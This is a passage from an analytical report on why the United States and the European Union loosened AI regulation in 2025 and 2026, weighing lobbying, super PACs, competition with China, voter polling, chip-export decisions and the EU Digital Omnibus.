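Sacks and Krishnan probably believed what they said about regulation. At a 2026 summit in India, Krishnan told the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism", and many conservatives with no AI investments would have said the same. Even Steve Bannon, who lobbied against Sacks's policies at Trump's Florida home, told NPR that the investments were not the main issue for him and that "my bigger problem is his judgment."

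If Trump chose advisers who already agreed with him, their investments may have changed nothing. That explains the repeal well, since he had promised it before he appointed any of them. But it doesn't explain the order against state laws well, because the Republican coalition was split on that question and Trump's election did not settle which side would win. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, and Bannon wanted AI developers to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understood the risks better.

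Sacks's presence in the White House probably helped bring about the order against state laws. The administration shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, but he kept pressing until Trump signed the order. An adviser closer to Bannon might have advised against it. Whether this counts as industry influence depends partly on why Trump picked Sacks. If it was because Sacks raised money for him, political spending helped produce the order, even if Sacks sincerely believed in it.

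### China and economic growth

Administration officials mostly justified the retreat as a way to stay ahead of China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump gave the same reason in September 2026 when he rejected calls from some AI companies' leaders for a slowdown. DeepSeek's R1 model made the fear of falling behind China more vivid, but it came out on the day of the repeal, too late to have influenced Trump's promise.

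Competition with China explains the retreat only in combination with the change of government. Biden also saw China as a rival in AI and restricted exports of advanced chips to it, but during the same years he made American developers report their largest training runs. The rivalry continued under Trump, whose administration drew a different conclusion about domestic rules.

The economic argument grew stronger after the repeal. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were heading for about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase alone equals about 1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, although some of the money pays for imported chips and foreign sites, which add nothing to American output. On 25 November, the government revised its estimate of annualized economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 up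 to 4.3%, and Axios reported that AI investment was one reason for the revision.

A president who wants growth has reason to avoid anything that might interrupt this spending, even if no company asks him to. This structural power can help explain why Washington resisted new federal duties in 2025 and 2026. It explains the repeal of Biden's reporting duty less well, because complying cost little compared with a data centre and companies were already investing heavily while the duty was in force.

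In practice, structural power is very hard to separate from lobbying, because lobbyists also argue that the country's economy and security depend on AI. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that bad policy could let other countries take the lead in AI, which would leave the United States poorer and less secure (Fortune, 2025). Birhane and colleagues studied news articles about AI policy and found that the national interest was one of the three most common justifications for decisions that favoured the industry. An official who repeats the argument might have heard it from a lobbyist or reached the same view by reading the growth figures.

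Sacks shows how economic arguments and financial interests mix. In November 2025 he wrote of AI investment, "A reversal would risk recession," and said the country must not go backwards. He was describing a real economic risk as a government official, but he was also an investor with hundreds of holdings that could lose value if it happened.

### Chip exports as a test

Export policy is a better test because officials who feared China had reason to block chip sales there, while Nvidia, a large American company, stood to profit from them. For years the government had stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, which cost the company an estimated $50 billion in sales. If officials mainly wanted to keep China behind, they should have kept the ban.

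Trump relaxed the export controls on AI chips sold to China in July 2025 and loosened them much more in December. That year Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. The extra $4.3 million was less than 0.01% of the sales at stake.

Other explanations also fit the decision poorly. Republicans had promised in their platform to secure "Strategic Independence from China", and in the AI Action Plan Trump's own advisers had asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. A general dislike of regulation does not explain it well, since Trump was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods at the time. Not all of the industry wanted it either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all supported tighter rules on chip exports.

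Krishnan defended the sales as a way to compete with China. He said the administration wanted American companies to earn more abroad and "to make sure that our ecosystem has market share". On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. The argument is serious, but Biden's officials had used the same rivalry to justify blocking the chips, so competition with China can be used to defend opposite policies.

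The timing is consistent with company influence. Officials tightened the rules in April 2025 and reversed course within three months, after Huang had argued against the restrictions and with no election in between. But the United States was also negotiating with China over trade, and access to chips was a useful concession to offer. The government also had a financial motive, since in December Trump demanded 25% of the revenue from the newly permitted sales. Huang's access to Trump probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbying budget, and he had that access largely because the company had become so important to the economy.

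The chip case, in which Trump sided with Nvidia when its wishes conflicted with the argument about competing with China, is still the best evidence that a company could move this administration away from its stated policy on China. It also weakens the claim that competition with China forced Trump to loosen the rules on AI developers. Most large companies wanted those rules loosened, and competition with China was also an argument for loosening them, so we can't tell from the outcome which of the two officials were following.

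### Did voters want weaker rules?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the people who elected Trump did not want fewer rules on AI, so voter demand probably does not explain the retreat.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, only 9% of Americans chose developing AI as quickly as possible over keeping safety rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In early 2026 the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, asked likely voters about a formal review of powerful models before release, according to the Star-Telegram. The polling centre AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in September 2026 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

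| Survey | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slows | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| University of Pennsylvania, Feb–Mar 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support a formal review of powerful models before release | – | 76% | 64% |
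| AP-NORC, Sept 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans in every survey, but most Republicans are worried too. Trump's supporters were also not asking him to put competition with China first. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China but were about as likely to want AI kept under human control.

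Republicans have become more confident that the government can regulate AI effectively, while Democrats have become less confident. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026 among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The most likely reason is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Republicans' greater confidence does not necessarily mean that they want less regulation.

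People who support AI rules in a poll may disagree about which ones. Gallup did not ask what rules people wanted to keep, and few respondents can have been thinking of Biden's reporting requirement. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but respondents could say yes to both without giving anything up.

Most voters in the 2024 campaign also cared more about other issues than about AI. Navigator Research later found that few Americans ranked AI as a priority, although 60% wanted more regulation. Many saw little difference between the parties on AI policy. In the University of Pennsylvania survey, 24% thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any of the eight policy areas covered. They may have been wrong, since Harris was vice president in the administration that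 had imposed the reporting duty.

Trump could therefore repeal the order without losing many votes, whether he was following his own beliefs, his advisers or his donors. By September 2026, only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, so unhappy voters had no obvious alternative.

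## Why did Europe loosen its rules without super PACs?

The European Union also loosened its AI rules in 2025 and 2026, although it has no super PACs and Trump does not govern it. Comparing it with the United States can therefore show which causes are necessary for a retreat. The European retreat was smaller, though, and did little for frontier developers. EU legislators postponed rules on AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices but kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models in force.

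### The liability proposal and the code of practice

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI products to sue. On 11 February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Poland, which chaired the meetings of national governments at the time, wanted to keep working on it (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The withdrawal became official in October 2025. This is a borderline case of retreat because the proposal was still far from becoming law.

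People involved gave different reasons for the withdrawal. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). A Commission official told a parliamentary committee that the main cause was the difficulty of the proposal (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, denied giving in to Trump and said the aim was to cut red tape (Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*).

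The announcement came just after Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission adopted its plan on the day Vance spoke, so the speech itself can hardly have caused the decision. American officials may have made the same points earlier in private.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide for developers on meeting their duties under the AI Act. It went through three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. The third draft, in March, made it optional for developers to assess some risks to fundamental rights. Virkkunen had already said in February that the code would limit reporting requirements, so this loosening fitted the Commission's stated aims. That doesn't show whether companies had persuaded the Commission to adopt those aims.

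### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act itself on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member governments adopted it on 8 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It also gave countries another year to set up "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under official supervision (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, *MARLA*, 2026).

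| AI Act provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 |
| A sandbox in every member state | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2027 |
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 Feb 2025 | Unchanged |
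| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Unchanged |

The delay to the high-risk duties will have lasting effects because a system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The company can also keep selling new units. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

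Legislators softened other duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support this. Legislators also moved industrial machinery from most of the AI Act to its own safety law, and the Commission must add similar requirements to that law by August 2028.

Some of the changes made the Act stricter. From December 2026 it bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The Commission's AI Office gained detailed powers to inspect and fine companies that build AI products on their own general-purpose models.

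The EU's extra duties for the most powerful models apply above 10^25 training operations (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). That is a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, so Europe's frontier regulation still covers more models than any American law.

### What technology companies spent in Brussels

Companies declare their EU lobbying budgets in the Transparency Register, a voluntary public database. Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, add up these declarations and produce most of the published totals.

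The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 figure covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels*, 2025), ten of which accounted for €49 million (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a newer total of €73 million, but this covers only the 23 largest technology lobbyists, each of which declares at least €1 million, so it does not mean that spending fell.

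Meta declares spending at least €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, compared with the $26.29 million it spent on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025. None of the European totals separates lobbying on AI from lobbying on privacy, competition or online content. The 23 technology lobbyists increased their declared spending by about 58% between 2020 and 2026, not much more than the increase of about 49% among the largest lobbyists across all industries.

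The declarations are often wrong. The two groups suspect that many companies report too little, but the register's staff found larger errors from companies reporting too much. After the groups complained in 2025 about suspected errors of both kinds, companies across all industries corrected entries worth almost €48 million. About 95% of that sum came from reducing or removing entries.

Large technology companies held 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to the two groups' figures in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). AI was the most common subject, according to *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025). Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because far more officials have had to publish their meetings since December 2024. *Who really has the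 EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access to the Commission represented corporate interests.

The Commission also invited industry to help it find rules to simplify. LobbyControl counted 138 participants at five workshops the Commission held while drafting the omnibus, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. This is better evidence than the spending totals that industry may have helped set the agenda, because the workshops were about the omnibus itself and took place before officials had settled its contents.

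### What companies asked for and what they got

The closest study of the text is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). It compares eight proposed changes to EU digital law with papers from companies and trade groups. Seven of the eight closely matched what the technology industry wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Only three of the eight concerned the AI Act, and the others would mostly weaken privacy law.

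The study covers the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the member governments later changed. The table follows the AI Act requests through to the adopted law and adds one request that the Commission did not take up. DigitalEurope is a trade group whose members include the largest American technology companies.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and DigitalEurope: start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | Start date depends on standards and support tools | Fixed dates, 12 to 16 months later than planned |
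| DigitalEurope: abolish compulsory registration of AI systems | No registration for systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
| Google: allow use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and models | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| Meta: pause the whole Act | No general pause | No general pause |

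FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes how the original proposal tied compliance dates to standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, but the result may be much the same. The standards bodies aim to finish by the end of 2026, which would give companies about the year they asked for before the first date in December 2027. If the standards are late again, companies will have less time than they wanted.

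The industry got much of what it asked for on timing and data, but it lost on registration, and Meta got nothing close to a general pause. Meta later complained in a paper for the Irish government that the wider digital package "falls significantly short".

Matching texts do not prove that the requests caused the changes. Several of the papers were replies to a public consultation on simplifying digital law, so the Commission had already chosen its general aim. Apple, DigitalEurope and others have rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The study itself attributes one privacy-law change mainly to insurers.

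### Competitiveness and late standards

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's competitiveness in September 2024. LobbyControl describes it as the start of the push to loosen digital law, because Draghi singled out the AI Act and data protection as obstacles. Less than two weeks later, Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI". At least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners. The letter came too late to influence Draghi's report, although companies may have lobbied him earlier.

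The report also preceded Trump's election, so Europe had its own reasons to reconsider its rules. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages, including some on farming, chemicals and pesticides, and technology lobbying can't explain most of them. As in the United States, AI companies benefited from a government that wanted less regulation in general. In Europe, the Parliament also had a right-wing majority.

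The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, and it is a good reason. Companies need these standards to know in detail how to meet the Act's broad requirements, such as managing risk or keeping a system secure. Nannini and colleagues found that only one of the seven main standards had completed its public consultation by early 2026, while the other six were still working drafts. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the deadline had stayed in August 2026, companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what officials would accept.

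Late standards fit as an explanation for which duties legislators postponed. Developers of general-purpose models already had a finished code of practice, and their duties stayed in force, although large American companies had strong reasons to want those duties delayed too. But late standards cannot explain the weaker duty on staff training, the wider use of sensitive data or the withdrawal of the liability proposal.

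### Pressure from Washington and from European governments

In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, warning them to "consider the consequences". Kroet reported that in October the European Commission said it was not considering a pause in the AI Act. Three weeks later the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. American pressure may explain the reversal, but so may the fact that the technical standards were unfinished.

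American officials complained at least as loudly about the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but the EU did not amend it. If fear of tariffs had been the main cause, that law would probably have been an early target. Trade pressure may have affected enforcement more than legislation. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine for Google under a competition law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

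Pressure from Washington is also hard to separate from lobbying. Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A tariff threat made at a company's request would be a form of corporate influence, but would never appear in the EU Transparency Register.

European businesses also wanted looser rules. BusinessEurope, which represents companies of all kinds and declares at least €6 million a year in lobbying spending, published almost 140 requests for the omnibus packages. The change for industrial machinery probably helps European manufacturers more than American AI developers.

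National governments wanted different things. Germany asked for changes to privacy law that resembled some of Google's requests, while Malta wanted more time to examine the digital package. The Commission could not have made the AI changes alone, because the governments and Parliament both had to approve them.

### What Europe adds to the American case

Europe loosened its AI rules without super PACs, so a retreat from regulation does not require them. Company influence may still have been necessary, because technology companies lobbied heavily in Brussels too. They also had structural power there, since European governments wanted AI investment and depended on trade with the United States.

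The American and European cases are also not fully independent. If donations helped American companies win Trump's support against EU rules, then American political money affected Europe too. Kaplan's remark makes this plausible, but the record does not show that any donation led to a particular threat.

The absence of super PACs also does not explain Europe's stronger rules on frontier developers. Trump ended the American reporting duty on his own, before the AI super PACs existed, whereas Parliament and most member governments would have had to agree to remove the European duties.
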